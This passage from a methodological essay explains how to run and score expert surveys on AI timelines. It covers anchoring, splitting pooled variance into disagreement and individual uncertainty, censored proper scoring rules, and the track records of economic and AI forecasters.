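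The organisers can solve this by randomising when people start. Suppose 400 experts agree to join, and a random 80 begin a year after the others. Any systematic difference between the two groups' answers at that point must come from the year of surveys or from people dropping out in the meantime. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so the comparison can detect only a large effect on any one question. Asking everyone for a single forecast at recruitment would let the organisers compare how much each group's answers had changed since then. If those changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin falls below four. The Michigan results suggest that this one early survey would have little effect on answers a year later.

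If the veterans do differ, the organisers need not discard their answers. A policymaker may prefer the opinion of experts who have thought about the question every month for a year. But ESPAI dates come mostly from people answering for the first time, so it would be a mistake to compare them with the veterans' dates and call the difference a change in expert opinion.

### Showing members their earlier answers

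Organisers must also decide whether to show members their previous answers. A reminder would prevent many of the false revisions caused by careless answers, because members who still agree with their earlier answer can repeat it. But seeing the old number may lead members who have changed their mind to revise too little.

Careless answers look like overreaction in tests of updating, while anchoring has the opposite effect because it spreads a single change over several waves. Suppose members who see their previous answer move only 70% of the way from it to their current belief. Someone whose belief rises from 30% to 40% and stays there will answer 37% in the next wave and 39.1% in the one after. Successive revisions then have a correlation of 0.3, which looks like slow updating.

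Nobody can say in advance whether anchoring or random error will distort AI experts' answers more, but the organisers can measure anchoring by showing earlier answers to a random half of the members on each question. Random errors mostly cancel out in a group's average, so a difference between the two halves' average revisions would mainly reflect anchoring. If the average rises by 6 points among members who can't see their earlier answers and by 4 among those who can, showing the answers has reduced the change by about a third. With 150 members in each half and a standard deviation of 10 points in their revisions, the margin of error on that two-point difference is about 2.3 points, so the organisers would have to combine several questions or waves to detect it.

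Some members of the hidden half will remember their earlier answers or look them up, which would make the two halves more alike and cause the comparison to understate the anchoring. Memory should matter less when surveys are months apart and when members give several probabilities instead of one memorable date.

Organisers can also ask for a new answer first and then show the old one beside it. A member who typed 45% after saying 30% last time can either correct a slip or confirm the change and explain it. The organisers should store both the first response and the final one. Only memory can anchor the first response to the old answer, while the final one should contain fewer slips. The corrections also give a rough measure of how much of the apparent revision was noise. Because members may learn to check their old answers before the next wave, a random part of the panel should never be shown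 theirs.

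## Does disagreement among experts measure uncertainty?

Disagreement among forecasters is a poor measure of their uncertainty, as shown by the records of the few economic panels that collect probability distributions as well as single-number forecasts. Many economists have used it as a measure because most surveys collect only one number from each forecaster. Readers of AI surveys often do the same. When experts give widely different dates for HLMI, they conclude that the future of AI is very uncertain, and if the dates later draw closer together, they may conclude that experts now know more.

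### Splitting the total spread

Suppose we pick a panel member at random and then draw a value at random from that member's distribution. Doing this many times produces the pooled distribution, which is the average of all the members' distributions. Let μᵢ be the mean of member i's distribution, σᵢ² its variance, and μ̄ the average of the means. The average squared value for member i is μᵢ² + σᵢ², so the pooled variance is

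average of (μᵢ² + σᵢ²) − μ̄² = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The first term on the right is the average individual variance, W. The second is the variance of the members' means, D, which measures disagreement. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Prediction*, derive this formula and apply it to a Bank of England survey.

Two very different panels can have the same pooled spread.

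| | Confident panel | Unsure panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members' mean dates for HLMI | Half 2037, half 2053 | All 2045 |
| Standard deviation of each member's distribution | 6 years | 10 years |
| Individual variance, W | 36 | 100 |
| Disagreement, D | 64 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the pooled distribution | 10 years | 10 years |

Both panels have an average date of 2045, but each member of the second panel is less sure than the members of the first. If the organisers collected only one date from each member, they would see a 16-year split in the first panel and perfect agreement in the second, and might think the second knew more. The organisers should also respond differently to the two results. Comparing members' reasons may help the first panel by showing that one half has overlooked something, but only new evidence is likely to help the second.

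### What the economic panels show

Zarnowitz and Lambros compared disagreement with uncertainty in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1987, reprinted 1992). They used forecasts from 1969 to 1981 by 80 regular members of the panel that became the US SPF. For inflation, the standard deviation of a member's own probability distribution averaged 0.84 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the members' single-number forecasts was 0.54. Disagreement also varied much more from year to year.

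Disagreement and individual uncertainty grew at different rates as the forecast horizon lengthened. For nominal output growth, disagreement nearly tripled between the shortest horizon (about one and a half quarters) and the longest (about four and a half), while individual uncertainty rose by only a fifth.

Pooling all horizons, Zarnowitz and Lambros found correlations between disagreement and uncertainty of 0.71 for output and 0.53 for inflation. Part of the correlation arises because both tend to be larger at longer horizons. When each horizon was taken separately, the correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.76, each based on 10 to 13 years of data. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that forecasters may keep their forecasts closer together when they are unsure, which would weaken the link.

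Boero and colleagues studied a calmer period, using 39 quarterly surveys between 1996 and 2005, each with 23 to 38 forecasters giving probabilities. For forecasts nine quarters ahead, the correlation over time between disagreement and individual uncertainty was 0.03 for inflation and −0.11 for growth, so disagreement was almost no guide to whether forecasters had become more or less sure.

For inflation at shorter horizons, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.86, but they fell to 0.02 and −0.08 when Boero and colleagues left out the surveys before mid-1999. Those early surveys cover the years after the Bank of England gained its independence, when forecasters came to trust its inflation target and were perhaps still learning how to answer the probability questions. Disagreement and uncertainty fell at about the same time, and that one episode produced the whole correlation. An AI panel could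 easily show a similarly misleading correlation if a single event, such as the release of ChatGPT, moved both measures at once.

Boero and colleagues note that earlier US results gave more support to disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty because they covered more turbulent years. With newer data, Rich and Tracy, among others, found less support for it in the US survey too.

Disagreement and individual uncertainty can also move separately, for reasons economists can explain. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same formula to a survey of inflation forecasts. When inflation is at the central bank's target, individual uncertainty makes up nine-tenths of the total. When it is below target, disagreement rises but individual uncertainty doesn't. When it is above target, both rise.

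### The errors that everyone shares

In 2010 the economists Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng explained that disagreement among forecasters leaves out the uncertainty they share. Part of every forecaster's error comes from shocks that nobody could foresee, which push all the errors in the same direction. For AI timelines, such a shock might be a war that cuts off the supply of chips, or an algorithm that nobody has thought of yet. If panel members ignore these possibilities, their forecasts may agree closely and all be wrong.

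The algebra resembles the earlier formula. If the outcome is x, the members' average squared error is

average of (x − μᵢ)² = (x − μ̄)² + D.

The first term on the right is the squared error of the panel's average forecast, which remains even if the forecasters all agree. This term should usually grow with the horizon because more shocks accumulate over a longer period. Disagreement is then a less reliable guide to uncertainty, which matters for AI timelines because they often look decades ahead. Binder, McElroy and Sheng's *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, by comparison, measures uncertainty in the European Central Bank's survey at horizons of one to five years.

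Forecasters can agree closely without being more accurate. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compares a panel of human economic forecasters with a panel of personas played by a language model. The middle half of the personas' forecasts usually spanned no more than 0.001 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points or more for the humans. Yet the personas' errors were often about as large as the humans', and in seven of sixteen comparisons they were identical. The personas agreed because they were nearly copies of one another, so their agreement was not evidence that the economy was easy to predict.

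We can also use the formula to check for overconfidence before the outcome is known. Since (x − μ̄)² can't be negative, the members' average squared error will be at least D. If they state their uncertainty correctly, W should match their average squared error over many questions, so W should usually be larger than D. In the confident panel above, W is 36 and D is 64, so the members expect an average squared error of 36 but will get at least 64 no matter when HLMI arrives. They are overconfident as a group, although we can't yet say which half is wrong.

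In the early US data, the standard deviation of output growth forecasts across members averaged 1.14 points at the longest horizon, while the average member's own distribution had a standard deviation of 0.98. Those forecasters' ranges were too narrow to account for their disagreement with one another, let alone any error they shared. At the other horizons, and for inflation, individual uncertainty was larger than disagreement on average.

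*Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2022) recommends that policymakers use the uncertainty of a typical forecaster drawn at random from the panel, which should include disagreement. If members state their uncertainty correctly, their average variance (W) already includes disagreement (D), so the pooled variance of W + D counts it twice and the pooled distribution is too wide. If members are overconfident because they allow for future shocks but not for the possibility that their colleagues are right, W is too small, and adding D may make the pooled distribution about right.

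### Why experts keep disagreeing

Forecasters may disagree because they have seen different evidence or because they interpret the same evidence differently. Sharing evidence should reduce only the first kind of disagreement. In *Why do forecasters disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) separate the two by following forecasts of the same year's growth and inflation as the year approaches. They used the Consensus Economics panel for the United States from 1991 to 2008, in which about 26 forecasters answered each month.

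The standard deviation of growth forecasts was 0.42 percentage points two years before the end of the target year and 0.07 points one month before. Differences in evidence can't easily explain this pattern. Growth tends to return to its long-run average, so less than a third of what someone knows about the economy today still matters two years later. If different evidence were the main cause, forecasters should therefore disagree less at long horizons. They disagree most there, so Patton and Timmermann conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from different beliefs about the long run or different models.

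Individual forecasters also tended to stay above or below their peers from year to year. When Patton and Timmermann divided forecasters into thirds each year by their growth forecasts, those in the top third at short horizons had a 63% chance of being there again the next year, compared with 33% if positions changed at random. At long horizons, forecasters in every third had a more than 50% chance of staying there.

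AI experts may well have lasting differences of this kind, but the argument about horizons doesn't carry over directly. It relies on growth returning to an average, whereas a difference in evidence about AI may affect forecasts more at longer horizons. Suppose one expert has seen internal data suggesting that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, while another thinks it doubles every eight. Their forecasts differ by a factor of about 2.8 after one year and 8 after two. So wide disagreement about 2040 could come from different evidence about 2026. The organisers could test this by giving a random half of the panel a common set of data before asking for forecasts. If that half disagrees less than the other, different evidence was part of the cause.

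### How AI experts' forecasts divide

LEAP asks experts for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of many quantities, so its organisers can separate individual uncertainty from disagreement. They fit a curve to each expert's three answers, pool the curves and apply the formula. Across all such questions in the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement.

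By the check above, that leaves no room for error in the panel's average forecast. The problem looks worse for some questions, such as what share of US sales of newly approved drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 and 2030. There, disagreement makes up 59% of the variance and individual uncertainty 41%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the experts' average squared error will be at least 44% larger than their own distributions imply, whatever the actual share turns out to be.

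This result is tentative because three percentiles in the middle of a distribution reveal little about its tails, and different tails would change both W and D. Careless answers and different readings of a question also add to D. For example, if the experts' means have a standard deviation of 10 points, and this includes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, a quarter of D is noise. Until the organisers measure this noise with repeat questions, LEAP's figures only suggest that experts' ranges are too narrow.

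A study of economists found much less disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of US economic outcomes in 2030 and 2050. The table shows how much of the total variance in their forecasts comes from disagreement. The rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

| Outcome | 2030 | 2050 |
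|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 16% | 20% |
| Labour force participation | 12% | 40% |
| Median household income | 7% | 32% |
| Unemployment rate | 16% | 25% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 14% | 19% |

Much of the difference from LEAP probably comes from the subject being forecast. Statistical offices have measured growth and unemployment for decades, so economists can start from the same record. There is hardly any record for the market share of AI-discovered drugs. But a shared record can mislead everyone in the same way. Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently in their survey and suggest that forecasters may have stayed too close to it, which would explain some of their agreement.

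Disagreement's share rises with the horizon for all five outcomes. For labour force participation, the standard deviation across economists rises from about 1.4 points for 2030 to 4.3 for 2050, while the standard deviation of a typical economist's own distribution rises only from 3.7 to 5.2. Zarnowitz and Lambros found a similar pattern over much shorter horizons. The economists may have very different models of the long run, as in Patton and Timmermann's account. They may also underestimate how much can happen in the extra twenty years, which would make their individual distributions for 2050 too narrow.

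The study also separates economists' disagreement about AI progress from their disagreement about its effects. Each economist gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. These varied widely, with the middle half of economists giving slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. But disagreement about these probabilities accounts for only 0.3% of the total variance in forecasts of growth in 2030, while disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounts for 16%. The median growth forecast was 2.0% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, so even a large change in an economist's scenario probabilities changes their overall forecast only slightly.

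Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI, whereas Cunningham had earlier concluded that they disagree about the pace of AI itself. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could imagine different levels of AI ability within the "rapid" scenario, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. They think this matters little because the written explanations suggest that respondents understood the scenarios in similar ways. Either way, similar growth forecasts don't show that a panel's members agree about AI timelines.

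### The spread of opinion in ESPAI

In the 2023 ESPAI, a quarter of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 60% or more, so no single date can represent both groups.

The formula becomes simpler for a yes-or-no event like this one. If member i gives it a probability of pᵢ and the average is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ.

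Suppose four equal groups of experts answered 0%, 10%, 50% and 80%. These answers are consistent with the quartiles of 1% and 60%. Their average is 35%, so the total variance is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275. The variance of the four answers is 0.1025, so disagreement makes up 45% of the total. That is close to LEAP's average, although the true share can't be calculated from the quartiles alone.

AI Impacts also publishes a confidence band around ESPAI's combined forecast. The band shows how much the average might have differed if AI Impacts had heard from other researchers of the same kind. Its width depends on the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but this doesn't mean that experts had moved closer together, because the survey also had almost four times as many usable HLMI forecasts. That increase alone would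 have shrunk the band by almost half.

The answers from the four groups above have a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. The margin of error on their average would be 2.9 points with 461 respondents, as in 2022, and 1.5 points with 1,714, as in 2023. With a million respondents it would be less than a tenth of a point, but a quarter of them would still answer 0% and another quarter 80%. To find out whether experts are converging, we should compare the quartiles across waves instead of the confidence bands.

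### Dates that have no variance

The formula works poorly for arrival dates because a small chance of a very late arrival can dominate the variance. If "never" is coded as 100 million years, as in the 2023 ESPAI, a forecast with a 1% chance that HLMI never arrives has a standard deviation of about ten million years, even if the other 99% lies between 2030 and 2040.

Excluding the possibility that HLMI never arrives doesn't always give a timeline a variance that can be split into parts. The person in the earlier example who thinks the yearly chance of HLMI is constant but unknown has a reasonable timeline with a median wait of 30 years, but the mean wait is infinite, so the variance is undefined.

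Probabilities for fixed dates avoid the problem, because their variance cannot exceed 0.25. But one date isn't enough. Suppose two people both give HLMI a 50% chance by 2045, but one gives 5% by 2035 and 95% by 2055, while the other gives 35% by 2035 and 60% by 2055. Their answers for 2045 are the same, and only the other two dates show that the first person is much surer about the timing. Organisers should apply the yes-or-no formula at each of several dates and report the results separately.

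Quartiles also work and are easier to explain. If someone gives HLMI only a 70% chance of ever arriving, their 75th percentile is "never". An analyst can rank that answer after every date and still find the panel's median, as long as fewer than half the members answer "never". Boero and colleagues use a similar measure of disagreement, half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the forecasts, so that a few mistaken answers can't distort it.

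The gap between the median lower and upper quartiles can differ greatly from the range a typical member gives. Suppose three members give lower and upper quartiles for HLMI of 2030 and 2034, 2035 and 2060, and 2050 and 2054. The median quartiles are 2035 and 2054, which are 19 years apart, although two of the three members gave ranges of only four years. LEAP's published figures take the median of each quartile separately, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the result isn't a typical confidence interval. They plan to report the gap between each member's own quartiles, which is the right measure of individual uncertainty.

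Forecasters also need to report the same kind of central forecast. In the Bank of England survey, 47% of single-number forecasts for growth two years ahead were more than 0.2 percentage points above the mean of the same person's distribution, and only 5% were that far below it. Some forecasters may have given a favourable scenario instead of an average. Similarly, AI experts asked for "a date" might give the most likely year, the median or the year they hope for, and some of these differences would be recorded as disagreement. Asking everyone for the median prevents this.

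### Telling convergence from shared overconfidence

Suppose that between 2027 and 2029, the range covering the middle half of panelists' median dates for HLMI narrows from 25 years to 10, and the typical gap between a panelist's own 25th and 75th percentile dates narrows from 20 years to 8. The panelists now agree more and are more confident in their own forecasts. They may have learned something, or they may all have adopted the same mistaken argument.

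Questions that resolve soon can help separate these explanations. If members judge their uncertainty well, about half of all outcomes should fall between their 25th and 75th percentiles. If that happens, their new confidence deserves some trust, but if only a quarter of outcomes fall in that range, the panel has probably become overconfident together. The organisers need many unrelated questions for this, because one surprise can affect all members' forecasts. Good judgement about next year's benchmark scores doesn't guarantee good judgement about HLMI, but ranges that are consistently too narrow on the easier questions would be a bad sign.

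The organisers can compare W with D straight away. If D is larger on many questions, even after they subtract an estimate of random error, members' ranges are too narrow to allow for their colleagues' views. If D is smaller, members may still be badly overconfident, because a shared mistaken assumption also keeps D small.

The comparison over time should include only people who answered in both waves, because turnover can change average uncertainty just as it changes average forecasts. *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) found that individual uncertainty varies a great deal among forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey. *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty* (Boero, Smith and Wallis) found that forecasters in the Bank of England survey who were more certain than their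 colleagues tended to remain so.

Forecasts of a fixed event draw together as it approaches, so the organisers should also measure convergence on questions that always look the same length of time ahead, such as the chance of HLMI within the next ten years. If members' answers to that question move closer together over successive waves, their views about AI are converging, and the near-term results can help show whether they are right to be more confident.

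## Scoring timelines before the event has happened

Survey organisers can score an AI timeline long before anyone builds HLMI, because each year without it tests part of the forecast. Someone who in 2020 gave HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 should score worse than someone who gave it 1%. To work out how much worse, the organisers need a scoring rule that can handle an event that hasn't happened yet, and they need to choose carefully which forecasts to compare.

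The simplest rule for scoring a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so someone who believes the probability is 30% and reports it expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 20% or 40% instead would raise the expected score to 0.22. The rule is called proper because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

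The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a whole distribution by adding up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. If F(t) is the probability that the event happens by time t, and it actually happens at time T, then

CRPS = ∫₀ᵀ F(t)² dt + ∫ from T to ∞ of (1 − F(t))² dt.

The first integral grows if the forecaster put too much probability on dates before T, and the second grows if they put too little. The score is in years, so someone certain of 2040 would score 7 if HLMI arrived in 2047. A panel that asks about a few calendar dates can instead add up the Brier scores for those dates, much as economists do when they score forecasts that divide probability among intervals.

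### When the date is still unknown

Nobody can compute the CRPS until T is known. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. The survivors' dates of death are right-censored, meaning that the researchers know only that they fall after the end of the trial.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by censoring the forecast in the same way as the outcome. The method keeps the forecaster's probabilities for every date up to today and combines everything later into a single outcome, "not yet". For timelines, "not yet" can also cover "never", which is hard to include in an average. An ordinary scoring rule can then be applied to the censored forecast.

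With the logarithmic score, the forecaster gets

−log f(T) if the event happened at time T, and −log(1 − F(c)) if it hasn't happened by today, c,

where f is the density, the probability per year at a given moment. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that this score is proper. The CRPS version stops both integrals at today:

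Suppose a forecaster gives probability F(t) to the event happening by time t, and we score the forecast at time c. The score, where lower is better, is ∫₀ᶜ F(t)² dt if the event hasn't happened by then, and ∫₀ᵀ F(t)² dt + ∫ from T to c of (1 − F(t))² dt if it happened at time T.

Suppose two people forecast at the start of 2027 when HLMI will arrive, and each thinks the yearly chance is constant. The short-timeline forecaster puts it at about 9%, which gives a median arrival date of the start of 2034. The long-timeline forecaster puts it at about 2%, which gives a median of the start of 2062. The organisers score both forecasts at the start of 2032.

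| Score at the start of 2032 (lower is better) | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| No HLMI yet: log score | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| No HLMI yet: CRPS up to today | 0.29 years | 0.02 years |
| HLMI arrived at the start of 2031: log score | 2.71 | 4.00 |
| HLMI arrived at the start of 2031: CRPS up to today | 0.57 years | 0.84 years |

In the first row, the short-timeline forecaster had given five years without HLMI a 61% chance, for a score of −log 0.61, or 0.50. The long-timeline forecaster had given it 91%, for a score of 0.10. The gap of 0.40 means that the long-timeline forecaster assigned about 1.5 times as much probability to what happened. An observer who trusted the two equally in 2027 should now be about 60% confident in the long-timeline forecaster, so five years without HLMI is modest evidence. If HLMI had arrived in 2031, the observer should instead be 78% confident in the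 short-timeline forecaster.

Relative to the other forecaster, the short-timeline forecaster loses about 0.08 for each year without HLMI and gains 1.6 if it arrives. The short-timeline forecaster therefore finishes ahead if HLMI arrives before about 2047, thirteen years after that forecaster's median.

The CRPS, unlike the log score, requires the organisers to fix the scoring date in advance. If they ended the scoring period on the day HLMI arrived, the second integral would always be zero, and members would score best by giving no probability to early dates.

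Extending the second integral to infinity while stopping the first at today causes the opposite problem. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed this version for predicting patients' survival and described it as proper, but Rindt and colleagues show that it isn't. In the example, the long-timeline forecaster would be penalized for doubting that HLMI would arrive by 2040 or 2060 if it came by 2032, and would get no credit for those doubts if it didn't. This forecaster would expect a score of about 2.2 years after honestly reporting a 9% chance of HLMI by 2032, but could lower that to about 0.2 by claiming to be certain that HLMI would arrive just before the scoring date, if not earlier.

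Until the event happens, even a proper score can only measure the probabilities members gave for dates that have already passed. If the event hasn't happened by 2032, two members who gave the same probabilities for every date up to then will get the same score, even if one has a median of 2045 and the other 2145.

### Comparing members fairly

Forecasts of a fixed event get easier as it approaches. If a question is about the end of 2028, a panel member who first answers it in November 2028 will usually score better than one who answered in 2026, even if both are equally good forecasters. Members who skip waves can gain the same unfair advantage by answering only when the outcome is nearly obvious.

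The remedy is to compare forecasts made on the same date. Suppose the panel's average Brier score on a question is 0.25 in the first wave, 0.16 in the second and 0.04 in the third. One member answers only the first two waves and scores 0.20 and 0.16. Another answers only the third and scores 0.06. The second member's average score is a third of the first's, and lower is better. But compared with colleagues who faced the same uncertainty, the first member did slightly better and the second did 50% worse.

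A 2025 forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, shows how much the date of an answer can affect a forecaster's rank. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 2% to about 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its staff member Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 and Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st. But Kokotajlo had answered before the o3 announcement and ranked 8th of the 138 people who did so, while Vollmer ranked 8th of the 275 who answered later.

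Economists often divide each person's error by the average error for that date, because some dates are harder to forecast than others. This works for research, but if prizes depend on the score, it can reward members for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose everyone else gives an event a 10% chance. Their average Brier score will be 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, so dividing by the average makes the same error count about eighty times as much when the event doesn't happen. A member who believes 30% would then do best by answering about 0.5%. Subtracting the other members' average score instead keeps the rule proper, because the member's answer can't change the amount subtracted.

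### Events that arrive early resolve first

Scoring milestones only after AI reaches them causes the most serious distortion. Suppose the same two forecasters predict 100 unrelated milestones, each with the 2% yearly chance that the long-timeline forecaster gives it. After five years, AI has reached about nine of them. On those nine, the short-timeline forecaster's total log score is about 13 points higher, because that forecaster gave a higher probability to dates in the next few years. On the 91 that haven't happened, the long-timeline forecaster leads by about 36 points. An analyst who waits for milestones to resolve scores only the nine, and so prefers the short-timeline forecaster even though the long-timeline forecaster's probabilities were correct.

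Giving questions a deadline doesn't by itself make early scoring fair. "Will it happen by 2040?" can resolve yes in 2028 but can't resolve no until 2041. Any such question that has resolved by 2028 must therefore have resolved yes, and a forecaster who answered 100% to all of them would have a perfect score.

Organisers should therefore choose a scoring date and, for every milestone, score each deadline up to that date, whether or not the event has happened. In 2032, they would score the 2028, 2030 and 2032 deadlines for all 100 milestones. An event that occurred in 2029 would count against those who doubted it would come by 2030, and an event that hasn't occurred would count against those who expected it. Organisers would not score answers about 2040 until 2040, even if the outcome is already known.

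### How much skill separates professionals

Even with a fair comparison, luck explains much of a forecaster's ranking. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan tested this in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?* (2010 working paper, journal version 2012), using forecasts from 309 members of the US SPF between 1968 and 2009. They measured each squared error relative to the average for the same quarter, then randomly reassigned each quarter's forecasts among the members who had answered that quarter. They repeated this a thousand times to see how good the best records would look if all members were equally able.

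The real records mostly looked no better than the shuffled ones. For growth in the current quarter, the forecaster ranked ahead of 95% of the others had an average squared error of a quarter of the norm. In 90% of the shuffles, the forecaster at that rank had an average squared error between 16% and 33% of the norm. Many of the top-ranked forecasters had answered only a few times and been lucky.

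Bad forecasters were easier to identify than good ones. Among members with at least ten forecasts, the worst had squared errors nearly seven times the average for current-quarter growth, while shuffling forecasts among members seldom produced a ratio above 3.4. When D'Agostino and colleagues removed the worst fifth, the remaining forecasters looked about equally able. The researchers suggest that some of the poor forecasters may not have taken the survey seriously.

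Later work finds more skill. Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, shuffled the forecasts while allowing for errors that persist over time and are shared among members, and found convincing evidence that some members of the same panel are better. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better*, applied the original test to probability distributions instead of single numbers and found that the leading forecasters were better than chance would explain one and two quarters ahead. He suggests this is because single-number forecasts are widely published and easy to borrow, while few people produce a distribution except for the survey. AI timelines resemble the distributions in this respect, so skill may matter more for them than for next quarter's growth.

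Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that some members of the European Central Bank's survey panel did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. An AI panel that identified its best members during two years of steady progress might therefore rely on the wrong people if progress suddenly accelerated.

### Professionals who rule out what happens

The European survey also shows why the choice of scoring rule matters. *How Informative are the Subjective Density Forecasts of Macroeconomists?* (Kenny, Kostka and Masera, 2011) describes a forecaster who, in January 2008, put a 70% chance on growth of 1.5% to 1.9% that summer and spread the rest over two other intervals. Growth came in between 0.0% and 0.4%, an interval the forecaster had given no chance, so the log score for that forecast is infinite.

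Between 1999 and early 2011, the typical regular panel member gave zero probability to the actual outcome for growth in 47% of surveys at the one-year horizon and 53% at two years. For inflation, the figures were 20% and 24%. A crude statistical model in which growth fluctuated around its past average gave zero probability to the outcome less than 10% of the time. The forecasters' distributions were much too narrow, and they were barely wider at two years than at one.

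Kenny and colleagues therefore used quadratic scores, which stay finite. The organisers of an AI panel could do the same, or could keep the log score and warn members that answering 0% means calling the event impossible. An online form could ask anyone who types 0% whether they mean less than one in a thousand.

Averaging the members' distributions produced a forecast at least as good as the top quarter of individuals for both variables and both horizons. Dropping the weak forecasters first might improve the average further, but in the published version of the study, Kenny, Kostka and Masera (2014) report that this is hard to do in real time. They had more than a decade of quarterly surveys, so a panel with a dozen scored questions is unlikely to succeed.

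### How AI forecasts have done over one year

The AI Digest survey collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of the site. They were unusually concerned about AI and expected it to advance quickly; half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
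| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
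| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for those on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some respondents had expected AI companies not to publish high scores on it, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose. The revenue forecasts had the largest error. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that someone who started from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, and assumed the usual tripling would still have forecast only about $19 billion.

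Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", and it did. A similar question about persuasion could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Panels that rely on a company's own measures will probably lose some questions this way.

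About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, close to the 80% they intended. For revenue and public concern, only 65% did. These results cover only seven outcomes in a single year, so they don't show that the respondents are well calibrated on benchmarks in general.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those with later dates (mean scores of −0.014 and 0.059, where higher is better). Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a difference this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project notes that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for that year, but the respondents with later dates forecast about as accurately,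 which by the same reasoning would suggest that it isn't.

### How AI forecasts have done over several years

Forecasts over longer periods have been less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that had answers by mid-2025.

| What AI achieved | Chance given by domain experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
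|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each group's answers as four probabilities of events that happened, the experts have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

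The Olympiad question asked in what year AI would win gold, so it can be scored this soon only because AI won early. It should be compared with every other milestone that participants might have expected by 2025, including those that AI hasn't reached. The experts' lead may reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI. They also expected faster progress on green technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. They forecast that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 and an actual 0.01. This helps to explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

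Neither superforecasters nor experts individually beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat trend extrapolation. An AI panel should publish the score for trend extrapolation next to its members' scores so that readers can tell whether the panel's forecasts are any better.

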